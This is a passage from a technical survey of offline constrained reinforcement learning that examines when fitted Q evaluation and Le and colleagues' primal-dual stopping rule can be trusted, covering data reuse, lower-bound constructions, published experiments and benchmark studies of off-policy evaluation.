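All these guarantees need e to hold for the policies the algorithm found. Theorem 4.2 bounds the error for a policy fixed before anyone looks at the data, but Algorithm 2 uses the same log to choose each policy with FQI and to evaluate it with FQE.

FQI tends to select policies that, by chance, look better in the log than they are. Suppose a car has twelve possible actions in a single step, each action leads to a crash half the time, and the log contains 100 records of each. The observed crash rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the lowest of the twelve averages about 0.42. FQI picks the action with the lowest rate. If the function class has a separate value for each action, FQE averages the same 100 records and returns that same rate, whereas an estimate from new records would average 0.5.

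Another problem is that the sample size in Theorem 4.4 accounts for the K passes and the m + 1 costs but not for the T rounds, each of which adds a policy to the mixture. In the proof, Le and colleagues calculate the probability that FQE is accurate for one policy drawn at random from the mixture, but the theorem concerns the average over the whole mixture. Suppose FQE's estimates were badly wrong for one policy in twenty on every possible log. The estimate for a randomly drawn policy would be accurate 95 per cent of the time, but the average would always include the error.

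One repair is to prove that FQE is accurate for all policies at once, so that it no longer matters how the algorithm chose among them. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for classifiers, covering every classifier in a class and every mixture of them. The sampling error in their bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its members can fit random noise.

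*Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) calculates how much more data such a bound needs for sequential decisions. The paper studies runs of H steps with S states, where the transition probabilities may change between steps. Its estimator builds a model from the logged frequencies and evaluates each policy in that model. FQE gives the same estimate if its function class has a separate value for every state, action and step, because each regression then just averages the logged targets.

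The table shows how many logged runs they need for an error of at most e, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here q is the logging policy's smallest positive probability of visiting any state and action at a given step. The last column is for H = 20 and S = 64, the number of squares in Le and colleagues' grid world.

| Policies that the bound covers | Runs needed | Relative to one fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
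| One policy fixed in advance | H²/(q e²) | 1 |
| Policies close to the best one in the estimated model | H³/(q e²) | 20 |
| All policies that pick one action per state and step | H³S/(q e²) | 1,280 |
| All policies, including randomised ones | H⁴S/(q e²) | 25,600 |

The third row comes from counting policies. With A actions there are A^{HS} such policies, and requiring the bound to hold for all of them adds the logarithm of that number, HS log A. Yin and colleagues also prove that any estimator needs at least order H³/(q e²) runs to cover all these policies, so some increase over the fixed-policy case is unavoidable.

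The second row does not directly cover the policies that Algorithm 2 learns, because it concerns policies that are nearly optimal for one fixed reward. In the constrained game, each policy is meant to be optimal for a combined cost whose multipliers depend on the log, and FQE has to evaluate the main cost and the constraint costs separately. Policy A, for instance, is far from optimal for the constraint cost alone.

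With function approximation the increase can be much smaller. Every policy from FQI picks the best action according to some function in F, so if F contains N functions, FQI can produce at most N policies. Covering all of them adds another log N to the bracket in FQE's sample size, the same increase as reusing the logged data in every pass. If F is infinite, approximating it with a finite set of nearby functions is not enough, because a tiny change in a function can change which action looks best. The bound must also account for how many different policies F can produce.

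Another fix is to use new records in every round. Each policy is then independent of the data used to evaluate it, but if FQE's error has to shrink with ω, the total number of records over about 1/ω² rounds grows as 1/ω⁴. Hong and Tewari describe the same growth in an earlier primal-dual algorithm for problems with linear structure, which needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ records for an error of ε because it used fresh data at every step of two nested loops. They reduced this to 1/ε² by restricting one of the variables to a set on which estimates from the whole log are accurate for all the algorithm's choices at once.

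With separate evaluation data, a union bound over the rounds seems to need fewer records. It divides the allowed failure probability δ among all the policies that the algorithm evaluates. For 250,000 rounds with two policies each, this adds log 500,000 ≈ 13 to a bracket of about 246 in the earlier example with γ = 0.9, so it requires about 5 per cent more records. The evaluation data must be separate because the union bound does not remove the dependence between a policy and the log that produced it.

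The user can split the log into two halves, then learn the policies and update the multipliers on the first half. FQE recomputes both ends of the gap on the second half, and the algorithm stops when this held-out gap is at most ω. The algorithm uses the second half only to determine when to stop, so the policies don't depend on it and the union bound over the rounds is valid. Halving the data raises the error by a factor of about √2. The test also needs a second evaluation of each π_t, so a round of the car-racing task would take 11K regressions instead of 8K, each on half the data.

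FQI needs a similar correction, because Theorem 4.3 bounds f for a cost fixed in advance, but λ̄ depends on the logged data. Any multipliers give a valid lower bound, so the user can round λ̄ to a grid chosen beforehand and run step 4 at the rounded value. With one limit, B = 10 and steps of 0.01, the grid has 1,001 points, and a union bound over them adds only about 7 to the bracket.

In the example, suppose the estimate of 0.26 for A's constraint cost came from a few lucky runs in the first half, while the second half gives the correct 0.30. The held-out gap is then 0.15, so the algorithm continues, but its updates still use 0.26. With exact FQI and a small step size, the share of A settles at about 24 per cent and the average multiplier near 1.2. The true gap then levels off at about 0.08, so the algorithm eventually stops if ω is 0.1 but never if ω is 0.05.

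Held-out data correct only for chance differences between the two halves. If FQE returns 0.26 because the function class cannot represent what happens after A's actions, or because neither half contains enough records of those actions, both halves can give the same wrong estimate. The held-out gap would again be 0.09, and the algorithm would stop with a true gap of 0.15.

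## Proofs that the conditions cannot simply be dropped

The guarantees so far assume that the log covers what the evaluated policy does and that the function class is complete. Lower bounds show whether a better proof or estimator could do without these assumptions. Each uses a problem on which every method, not just FQE, fails unless the log is enormous. The problem has two versions that produce the same or nearly the same log, but the policy's cost differs between them. Most of the original papers use rewards, but this section uses costs, which doesn't affect the arguments.

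### The combination lock

The simplest construction, the combination lock mentioned earlier, keeps completeness and removes coverage. Le and colleagues describe it in an appendix. In this chain of N states, moving right advances the agent one state, moving left returns it to the start, and only the last state has a cost. If the logging policy picks left or right with equal probability, a run reaches the last state in N − 1 moves with probability 2^−(N−1).

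Suppose N = 21, γ = 0.95 and the last state is a crash that ends the run and has a constraint cost of 1. The policy that always moves right crashes after 20 moves in every run, so its constraint cost is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If the log contains 5,000 runs of 20 moves each, the same number of runs as in Le and colleagues' grid-world log, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that it contains no crash. Longer runs allow repeated attempts, but the logging policy still needs about 2.1 million steps on average to move right 20 times in a row.

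A log without a crash would be the same if the last state had a constraint cost of 0. The policy's constraint cost would then be 0 instead of 0.36, so any estimate from this log is off by at least 0.18 in one of the two cases. A better function class doesn't help, because a table with one entry for each state and action is already complete here.

Each extra state doubles the number of runs needed. The growth is exponential for any logging policy that moves left with at least some fixed probability in every state, but the rate depends on that probability. If the logging policy moved right 95 per cent of the time, more than a third of its runs would reach state 21. Discounting also reduces the effect of distant crashes. At γ = 0.95, a crash 200 steps ahead adds only about 0.00004 to the cost.

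### Covering the features but not the states

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved, in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, that for sequential decisions, a log that contains every feature often enough does not guarantee accurate predictions from a fitted linear function. Such a log is enough in ordinary regression, where it determines all the weights, so the fitted function predicts well even for inputs that the log lacks.

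Their construction has d features and runs of H steps. With d = 8 and H = 10, each step has four ordinary states, numbered 1 to 4, and a fifth state called the hub. From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next step's hub, and action 2 leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. From a hub, both actions lead to the next hub. Each of the eight pairs of an ordinary state and an action has its own feature, and the hub's feature vector is half the sum of the four vectors for action 1. So a linear function that gives each of those four pairs the value q must give the hub the value 2q.

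Runs start in the first hub and so never leave the hubs, but the log contains only ordinary states, with all eight pairs equally common. Ordinary states have no cost until the last step, where the cost is +1 or −1 at random, with a mean of either 0 or 1/1,024. The hubs' costs are set so that the Q function of every policy is exactly linear in the features. The value doubles at each of the ten hubs going back from the last step, so the cost of a run is 0 if the mean is 0, and 1 if the mean is 1/1,024.

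In the log, these cases differ only in the average of the random costs in the last step, and detecting a mean of 1/1,024 takes on the order of a million records. In general, any estimator needs on the order of (d/2)^H records, which is about 10¹² for 20 steps. Repeated regression gives an unbiased estimate here, but with 10,000 records of the last step, its standard deviation is about 14, while the true cost is 0 or 1.

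The log covers the features as well as any log could, since the feature vectors have length at most 1 and the log contains every direction equally. But the log contains no hub, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. Completeness also fails. If the current function assigns the value v to the next hub, the Bellman operator assigns v to the ordinary states under action 1. A linear function with those values would have to assign 2v to the current hub, but the operator assigns it v plus that hub's cost.

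This bound applies to evaluation, which is FQE's task. Wang and colleagues extend it to learning by adding an initial choice between stopping at a cost of 0.5 and entering the hard problem. A learner that cannot tell whether entering has a cost of 0 or 1 can choose wrongly and incur a cost 0.5 above the optimum. They also prove an exponential bound for logs that come from a single policy, but under a weaker form of linearity, because the log always allows evaluation of the policy that produced it.

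The discounted case can be even worse. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives an example with only two states and one feature. State A leads to state B at no cost, and B repeats forever at an unknown cost r per step. The feature is γ in A and 1 in B, so the true Q function is the feature times r/(1 − γ). The log contains only the step from A to B. If γ = 0.9 and r is between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of starting in A can be anywhere from 0 to 9, and infinitely many copies of that step would not narrow the range.

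If FQE's current weight on this log is θ, its estimate for B is θ and the target for A is γθ. The feature in A is γ, so the regression returns θ again. FQE therefore keeps its arbitrary starting weight through every pass and fits every record perfectly. The inherent Bellman error, measured over the log, is zero.

Duan and Wang's measure of feature coverage, 1 + χ²_F, is 1.21 here, close to its best possible value of 1. Their error bound doesn't apply because they assume completeness for all states, which fails in B. Feature coverage can replace state coverage when the class is complete, but not in general.

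### Covering the states without completeness

Even when the log covers the states, completeness cannot simply be dropped. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that coverage and realizability alone are not enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved the conjecture for learning a policy, and its construction extends to evaluation.

The only decision comes at the start. Action 1 leads to a state with a known cost. Action 2 leads to a random state in a hidden subset of a very large set of middle states. States in this subset lead to final state X or Y, and the other middle states lead to final state Z or Y. A run that enters a final state stays there. X costs 1 per step and Y costs nothing. The log covers every middle state equally, including those that action 2 never reaches, but it has no records that start in Z. The problem has two versions, whose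 costs for γ = 0.9 are given below.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that action 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Reachable middle states lead to | X with probability 1/4, otherwise Y | X with probability 1/2, otherwise Y |
| Unreachable middle states lead to | Z with probability 3/4, otherwise Y | Z with probability 1/2, otherwise Y |
| Cost per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
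| Share of logged middle states leading to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Cost of action 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cost of action 2 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Action 2 is better in version 1 and worse in version 2, but the overall frequencies in the log are the same. A record of action 2 at the start identifies one reachable state. To learn anything from it, the user also needs a record of what happens next from that same state. When there are far more states than records, the log almost never contains such a record. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^{1/3} records, where S is the number of states. When the states are images, S is so large that no log could be big enough.

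The conditions other than completeness are easily met. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16, and the function class has two members, one of which is the correct Q function of every policy in version 1 and the other in version 2. The calculation for FQE isn't in the paper, but it follows from the table. Neither function distinguishes between the middle states, so each regression depends only on the average target, which matches whichever function FQE starts from. With a large log, FQE therefore returns the function it started from in both versions.

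One objection is that real logs do not contain states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for logs generated by a mixture of policies. The number of records it requires is at most of order 2^{1/(1−γ)}, which is about a thousand at γ = 0.9 and 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. That number is also at most of order 2^{C/32}, where C is the largest concentrability coefficient allowed, so it is small unless C is in the hundreds.

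Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the number of runs needed for policy evaluation can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even when the log consists of complete runs from one policy, there are two actions, the function class is small and contains the true Q function, and the concentrability coefficient grows only polynomially.

Jia and colleagues attribute the difficulty to states that no function in the class distinguishes. If the log rarely contains the same state twice, a learner can do no better than pool these states and average their logged transitions. The learner then depends on coverage in the pooled problem, which can be much worse than in the real one. In Foster and colleagues' construction, action 2 never leads to Z, but pooling the middle states makes it appear to do so three-eighths of the time, and the log has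 no records of the cost at Z. Jia and colleagues also give an example in which the ordinary coverage coefficient is of order H³, where H is the horizon, while the pooled one grows exponentially with H.

These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee that assumes only coverage and a function class containing the right Q function. On a particular problem, FQE may still be accurate with much less data than the worst case requires.

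### Checking the conditions on the log

Users cannot, in general, check completeness by looking at how well the regressions fit. Le and colleagues cite chapter 11 of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to explain why. Sutton and Barto show that the Bellman error is not learnable, because two problems can generate the same data while the same function has different Bellman errors in each.

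Suppose a log contains a thousand different bends, each once, and a crash follows half of them. Either every bend leads to a crash with probability one-half, or half of the bends always lead to a crash and the rest never do. A function that predicts 0.5 at every bend is right in the first case and wrong by 0.5 at every bend in the second, but its squared error on the log is 0.25 in both. This error is the sum of the squared Bellman error and the variance of the target, which we cannot separate with only one outcome per bend.

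The same example shows why completeness cannot be checked from the log. If every function in the class has the same value at all bends, the class can represent the expected targets in the first version but not in the second. In the second version, a policy that reaches only the dangerous bends would have an estimated crash probability half its true one.

Repeated visits to the same bend would settle the matter, but a log of camera images rarely contains the same state twice. Knowing in advance that transitions are deterministic would also help, because the variance is then zero. Foster and colleagues note that state coverage and a class containing the right Q function are then enough for learning. But a good fit is informative only about states in the log. Amortila and colleagues' problem is deterministic and FQE fits its log perfectly, yet the estimate can be wrong by as much as 9.

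Poor coverage is sometimes easier to notice. In the lock with 5,000 runs, a user who counted records would find almost none beyond state 14. But Algorithm 2 does not count records, and counting is impossible when every state is new.

The lock also shows how the stopping rule behaves when the log contains no crash. Let τ = 0.1 and B = 10, and suppose each left move adds a little to the main cost while right moves add nothing. If the table starts at zero, FQE estimates every policy's constraint cost as zero. Suppose that in every round FQI returns the policy that always moves right. The multiplier then falls, and once its average reaches 1, the upper value is 0, the lower value is −0.1 and the estimated gap is 0.1.

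The policy's true constraint cost is 0.36, so the true upper value is about 2.6. The true lower value is at most 0.26, the policy's Lagrangian at a multiplier of 1, so the true gap is at least 2.3. The estimated constraint cost is zero, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. If the last state had zero cost, the log and the estimated gap would be unchanged, and the estimate of 0.1 would be correct.

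This argument applies to any test computed from the log and any condition that would make the estimates accurate. If a test could confirm such a condition, it would do so in both versions of the problem, but the estimates cannot be accurate in both. The user therefore has to justify the condition with knowledge from outside the log, such as how the data were collected or how the system works.

### Conditions that later methods use instead

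Foster and colleagues mention methods that can work without completeness. These methods use a second function class for density ratios, the quantities that van der Laan and Kallus use as weights. They need coverage, and they need one class to contain the right Q function and the other to contain the right density ratio. The lower bound still holds because their data requirement grows with the size of the second class. In Foster and colleagues' construction, that class would need a different function for every possible hidden subset. The logarithm of the number of functions grows in proportion to S, so the guarantee again requires more records than anyone could collect.

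Another alternative is to strengthen coverage by requiring that no single transition be much more likely to lead to a state than that state is to appear in the log. Foster and colleagues note that a function class containing the right Q function is then sufficient. Their construction violates the stronger coverage requirement because unreachable states lead to Z, which the log does not cover.

Learning may not require a log that covers every policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) requires coverage of one target policy and uses learned density ratios. One of its lemmas bounds how far the learned policy's action probabilities are from the target's by twice the error in those ratios. A log that covers one good policy may therefore be enough to find that policy but provide little information for evaluating the cost of others.

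Guarantees of these kinds now exist for constrained problems too. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) cites primal-dual-critic methods and linear-programming methods under partial coverage. The primal-dual-critic algorithm of Hong, Li and Tewari requires realizability conditions instead of completeness. Hong and Tewari's 2025 algorithm also weakens the coverage condition, so the log does not have to cover every policy.

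The linear-programming approach replaces the policy in the Lagrangian with a density ratio w and adds a value function V as an opponent:

L(w, V, λ) = E[V(x₀)] + average over the log of w(x, a)·( c + λ·g + γV(x′) − V(x) ) − λ·τ.

Here w counts discounted visits without rescaling them to sum to 1. If w is the true ratio of some policy, the terms in V cancel, leaving that policy's ordinary Lagrangian. If it is not, visits into some state don't balance visits out of it, and choosing a V with a high value at that state can raise the cost. In the lock, a plan that moves right into a state with no logged records breaks this balance, so the method penalises it instead of relying on an arbitrary starting value. The expression is also linear in V(x′), so one next state per record is enough to estimate it.

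In principle, one can still compute a gap in this formulation by finding each side's best reply within its class. But this gap is defined for the chosen classes and the logged average, so it bounds the true gap only if the classes contain the required functions and the log covers the target policy. In general, one cannot confirm these conditions or completeness from the log.

The situation is better when there is only one decision per run. Latham and Moharrami study a language model that chooses one response to each prompt. They learn the rewards from logged human preferences and require a minimum expected reward for a protected group. They assume that each reward is linear in known features and that the logged comparisons identify its weights. For any policy π, the error in its estimated expected reward is then at most

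β_N · ‖ E_π[φ] ‖, with the length measured by V_N⁻¹,

where φ is the feature vector, β_N is a confidence radius that shrinks with more data, and V_N summarises the feature differences in the logged comparisons. The bound is large when the policy's average features point in a direction that few comparisons cover. It holds for all policies at once, including those chosen using the same log, because it follows from a single confidence statement about the weights. Subtracting it from the estimated reward gives a lower bound that a user can compare with the required minimum.

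Such a bound is possible because no later regression can amplify the error, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' observation that covering the features is enough when H = 1. The bound still depends on the rewards being linear in the chosen features. Latham and Moharrami warn that fitting a linear model doesn't show that the rewards are linear, and that if the model is wrong, the remaining error need not vanish with more preference data.

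## Experiments that ran the stopping rule

The lower bounds describe worst cases, so they don't show how the stopping rule behaves on ordinary problems. Le and colleagues ran the first tests in 2019, on two simulated tasks. The simulators let them run each mixture and measure its true costs without FQE.

| | Frozen Lake | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| State | One of 64 squares | Three recent camera images |
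| Actions | 4 | 12 |
| Log | 5,000 runs | About 94,000 transitions |
| Limits | Cost of falling into a hole at most 0.1 | Braking and distance from the lane centre, each at most 75% of an unconstrained agent's level |
| Bound B | 30 | 10 |
| Step size η | 50 | 0.01 |
| Estimated gap plotted | Yes | No |
| Tolerance ω, number of rounds, discount γ | Not stated | Not stated |

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid to reach a goal. A run ends at the goal, with a main cost of −1, or in a hole, with a constraint cost of 1. The estimated gap fell quickly and steadily towards zero, which Le and colleagues take as support for their theory. In the simulator, the mixture always stayed within its limit, and its main cost approached that of an agent trained by online Q-learning without a limit.

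This run provides little evidence about whether a small gap indicates safety, because the mixture was already within its limit when the gap was large. The grid is also an easy case for FQE. It has only 256 square-action pairs, so 5,000 trajectories of even ten moves each would give about 200 records per pair on average.

Le and colleagues describe the logging policy in two ways, so it is unclear how evenly the log covered those pairs. In the main text, the policy follows the shortest path to the goal with some random suboptimal moves added. In the appendix, it moves at random 95 per cent of the time and otherwise follows a trained agent. The first policy concentrates the log around the routes that a good policy takes, while the second rarely reaches the goal.

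The limit of 0.1 is about 75 per cent of the logging policy's own constraint cost, which means that cost is about 0.13. An agent that moves almost at random would probably fall into a hole in most runs, so the main text's description fits that figure better unless the discounting was heavy.

### Why the gap closed so quickly

For ω = 0.1, Theorem 4.1 guarantees a stop within 998,000 rounds with a step size about 60,000 times smaller than the η = 50 that Le and colleagues used. At η = 50, the part of the bound that does not shrink with more rounds is 2 × 50 × 30 = 3,000, but no gap in this problem can exceed 31. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the fast convergence.

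A better explanation is that meeting the limit barely raises the main cost in this task. Every completed run ends at the goal or in a hole, so a policy that reaches the goal more often also falls less often. The mixture met the limit and matched the unconstrained agent's main cost, so the best multiplier is zero or close to it.

The gap in that case is easy to calculate if moves are deterministic, FQE is exact, and FQI finds the shortest safe route in every round. The mixture then never falls, and the gap is 0.1 times the average multiplier. The multiplier starts at 15. The agent stays 0.1 below its limit, so at η = 50 the first update multiplies the safety weight by e⁻⁵ before rescaling. The multiplier drops to 0.2 and is practically zero after that. The gap is 1.5 in the first round, 0.76 in the second and 0.30 in the fifth, and it falls below 0.1 in round 16. With the theorem's step size,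 it would take about 250,000 rounds to fall below 0.1.

The large step size would not work as well if meeting the limit made the main objective worse. In the earlier example with policies A and B, where the best multiplier is 1.2 and the bound is 10, a step size of 50 makes the multiplier swing between about 0.8 and almost 10. The algorithm still plays A in one round out of five, which is the right mixture, but the average multiplier settles near 7. The gap levels off at about 0.29 even with exact values, so with ω = 0.1 the algorithm would never stop.

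### Car racing

The car-racing task is a harder test because its objectives conflict. The agent earns a reward for each new tile of track and pays a small penalty for each time step. An agent driving fast tends to cut corners and brake often, but the limits restrict both braking and distance from the centre of the lane. The early mixtures broke the braking limit. After several rounds, the mixture met both limits and did about as well on the main objective as an agent trained in the simulator without limits.

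Changing the multipliers therefore seems to have helped here. Le and colleagues also tried a grid of fixed multipliers, learning one policy for each setting with either FQI or least-squares policy iteration, which uses linear functions. Only about 10 per cent of these policies met both limits, and none of those learned with least-squares policy iteration did.

Le and colleagues also report that the individual policies in their mixture almost always met the constraints, so the average over the mixture did not mask many unsafe policies.

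The stopping rule remains untested on this task. Le and colleagues plot the main cost and the two constraint costs, but not the estimated gap. Their project page has items labelled "iteration 1" and "iteration 5", which suggests that driving changed visibly within a few rounds, but the labels don't show whether the gap test ended the run.

The theorem does little to fill this gap in the record. If γ was 0.95, the discounted braking cost could be as high as 20. The part of the bound that more rounds cannot reduce would then be 2 × 0.01 × 10 × 20² = 80. A mixture would have to exceed its braking limit by 8 to incur a penalty that large, so the theorem would allow the algorithm to settle on a very unsafe mixture. The starting multipliers also matter because the step size is small. Each starts at 3.3, and a policy that exceeds a limit by 5 raises that limit's multiplier by only about 5 per cent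 before rescaling.

The number of runs in the log is also uncertain. The technical report gives about 1,500, or about 63 transitions per run, while the conference version gives about 5,000, or about 19 per run. Both give the same total of 94,000 transitions. Every run starts at the same point on the track, and the longest lasts 469 time steps, so the log probably contains many more transitions from the beginning of the track than from later parts. Neither version tests how this uneven coverage affects the gap.

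### Later runs of the algorithm

*Constrained Offline Policy Optimization* (Polosky, da Silva and colleagues, 2022) used Le and colleagues' algorithm as a baseline for its method, COPO. COPO first learns a policy that ignores the constraints, then looks for the closest policy that meets them, measuring closeness by how often the policies visit each state and action.

Polosky and colleagues' first task is a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent earns a reward of 1 per step for walking anticlockwise around the outer edge and 0.5 for doing so further in. Entering the leftmost or rightmost column incurs a cost of 1. The log has 1,000 runs of up to 250 steps from a random policy. They ran each method 100 times at each of five limits on the average cost per step, and they report that both methods met every limit.

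| Limit on cost per step | Reward per step, Le and colleagues' algorithm | Reward per step, COPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.742 | 0.761 |
| 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.840 |
| 0.6 | 0.812 | 0.901 |
| 0.7 | 0.866 | 0.992 |
| 0.8 | 0.901 | 0.992 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the best possible reward is easy to work out. A lap of the outer edge takes 16 steps and enters a costly column on 10 of them, for an average cost of 0.625 per step. At limits of 0.7 and 0.8, the agent can therefore always walk the outer edge and earn 1 per step. Le and colleagues' algorithm fell short of that reward by 0.13 and 0.10, respectively.

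An accurate gap test with a small tolerance would not have accepted these mixtures. Perhaps the tolerance was large, the runs ended without passing the test, or errors in FQI or FQE made the gap look too small. Polosky and colleagues report neither the gap nor the tolerance, so we can't tell which of these happened.

The safety result also calls for some caution, because the table gives a single "yes" for each method and limit, not the number of trials that met the limit. At the limit of 0.4, twice the standard error of the baseline's cost was 0.037. If that standard error is for the mean over 100 trials, the costs of individual trials had a standard deviation of about 0.19. In that case, some trials probably exceeded the limit unless the average cost was well below it.

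The second task uses a simulated two-legged robot with a limit on how often it exceeds a set speed. The robot's actions are continuous, so Polosky and colleagues replaced FQI with AlgaeDICE, a learning method based on density ratios. They drew ten logs from a policy trained only for reward. Both methods reached a similar reward, but the modified baseline's constraint cost was 10.4 per cent higher than COPO's. The narrower logs may explain this difference, but the learner and the task also changed, as did the logging policy, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of coverage.

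Polosky and colleagues argue that the baseline guarantees only that a point estimate of the cost converges to a value below the limit. This understates the theory, since Theorem 4.4 applies to finite logs. But the theorem's error bound is so loose that the criticism is fairer in practice.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, which shares an author, Yue, with the 2019 paper, reports a rerun closer to the original. It again uses car racing, with FQI and exponentiated gradient, but the constraints limit slow driving and driving near the edge of the track. The version with γ = 0.95 reduces to Le and colleagues' algorithm. The other two lower the discount factor to 0.925 and 0.90 to make the policies more robust to changes in the car.

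Each version ran for 25 rounds, which was enough for a gap below 0.01, according to the paper. With B = 10, as in the original experiment, and violations of at most 1, Theorem 4.1 would require about 17.6 million rounds for that tolerance.

Such a small gap after 25 rounds also shows that the search was easy. Each policy makes up 4 per cent of the mixture, so if FQI found the best response to the average multipliers, every policy, including the first, had a Lagrangian value within 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 of the best response's value.

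The gap in this experiment was calculated from the simulator's policy values, not from FQE estimates. The experiment supports the game-playing part of the algorithm, but it doesn't test whether FQE can supply reliable values for the stopping rule.

The paper also tests the mixtures after changing the car's engine power, inertia, braking strength or steering angle. The versions with smaller discounts generally satisfied more of the constraints in the changed environments, even though all three had passed the same gap threshold. So a gap computed for one car does not measure how safe the same policy will be in another, even when the values come from a simulator.

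Some newer methods do not measure the gap. The guarantee in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) assumes enough rounds for the optimisation error to fall below the statistical error. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies it has learned. Because the analysis determines the number of rounds, experiments have no estimated gap to compare with the true one.

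### The missing comparison

None of the three papers that ran the algorithm reports both an FQE-based gap and the true gap for the same mixture, and no other published run is known to do so. The experiments show that the algorithm can find good policies within the constraint limits, but not how often a mixture that passes the test is unsafe or far from optimal.

Frozen Lake would be a good test. It has 64 squares and known transitions, so a computer can calculate the true cost of any policy and the true best reply to any multipliers. A researcher could run Algorithm 2 on many independently generated logs and record the estimated gap, the true gap and the true violation each time it stops. Repeating this with logs that contain few falls, or with a function class too small to represent the values, would test the algorithm under conditions where the theory predicts trouble. The limit should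 also be strict enough that meeting it worsens the main objective, because otherwise the multipliers fall to zero and almost any good policy passes.

Polosky and colleagues' design came closest to this, with 100 trials at each limit, and lacked only a record of both gaps in each trial. Many trials are needed because a single safe run is weak evidence. If 59 independent runs passed the test and none broke its limit, a researcher could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of passing runs are unsafe. That conclusion would apply only to logs collected in the same way on the same task.

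## How accurate fitted Q evaluation is in tests, and what confidence intervals add

Without a run that records both gaps, the closest evidence comes from tests of FQE alone. In these tests, researchers estimate a policy's cost from a log and compare the estimate with the true cost, which they find by running the policy in a simulator.

### The comparison in the original paper

In each of their two tasks, Le and colleagues picked one policy and estimated its constraint cost from random subsets containing 10 to 100 per cent of the logged transitions, with 30 trials at each size. They compared FQE with two doubly robust estimators and with per-decision importance sampling, which weights each logged cost by how much more likely the chosen policy was than the logging policy to take the actions up to that step.

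In Frozen Lake, FQE did about as well as the doubly robust estimators, and its estimates approached the true cost as the subsets grew. In car racing, it was far more accurate than the other methods. Le and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't give the errors as numbers.

The car-racing task was unusually hard for the other methods. Importance sampling gives a logged run zero weight from the first step where the driver's action differs from the policy's. If the driver chose uniformly at random among the twelve actions, about one run in 62 billion would match the policy for ten steps. Importance sampling usually estimated a cost of zero, which for a constraint cost would look like perfect safety. Making the policy slightly random still left large errors.

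The doubly robust estimators needed a model of the car's movements. Le and colleagues compressed each image to 32 numbers and trained a recurrent network on separate data to predict the next state, but its predictions became unreliable after several steps. The result is therefore better evidence that these alternatives fail on long image sequences than that FQE is accurate enough to check whether a policy stays within a limit.

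All the trials also drew on a single log. At 100 per cent of the log, the 30 trials use the same records, so their estimates can differ only because of randomness in training. Even if the estimates agreed closely, a user would not know how much the estimate would change with a new log.

### Tests across many tasks

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le, Jiang and Yue, 2019) made a much larger comparison, testing 33 methods on eight tasks, from small graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro. It took the true value of each policy from 10,000 simulated runs and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

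No method was best in every condition. FQE's error was within 10 per cent of the smallest error of any method in 23.7 per cent of the conditions. The figure was 30.0 per cent for MAGIC, which combines FQE with importance weights, and 4.7 per cent for the best pure importance-sampling method. FQE did particularly well when data were scarce.

Voloshin and colleagues found that a mismatch between the logging policy and the new one reduced accuracy more than long runs did. When they started with short runs and similar policies, lengthening the runs made the estimates ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in mismatch made them a hundred times less accurate. This is a concern for Algorithm 2, because a user whose logged drivers broke the limits wants a policy that behaves differently from them.

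In Enduro, the worst case, runs lasted 1,000 steps and none of the methods in FQE's class clearly beat a plain average of the logged returns. That average is the same for every policy, so we can't use an estimator that does no better to tell whether a new policy is safer than the logged one.

Voloshin and colleagues divide the squared error by the square of the true value, which makes their error measure hard to translate into a safety margin. If the limit on the constraint cost is 0.1, a policy with a true cost of 0.01 and an estimate of 0.03 is safe and passes, although its relative squared error is 4. A policy with a true cost of 0.12 and an estimate of 0.09 has a relative squared error of only 0.06, but it passes despite being unsafe.

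FQE also has its own settings, such as the network and the number of passes. In supervised learning, a user would choose them by the error on held-out records, but Voloshin and colleagues point out that off-policy evaluation has no comparable signal. They add that repeated regression with neural networks typically does not converge, so the user has to decide when to stop. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, argues that FQE's dependence on its settings undermines its usefulness in practice and proposes four selection methods, which differ in computing time and in how much mismatch they tolerate. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses the wider problem.

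For the stopping rule, the user should fix these settings before the run, because trying several networks and keeping the one with the smallest estimated gap tends to favor the one whose errors lower the estimate most.

### Ranking policies and measuring them

Much of the favourable evidence for FQE concerns a different task, choosing the best policy from a set, which requires only ranking the policies correctly. Suppose three policies have constraint costs of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20, and FQE estimates them as 0.02, 0.09 and 0.17. The ranking is correct, but with a limit of 0.1 the second policy passes when it should fail.

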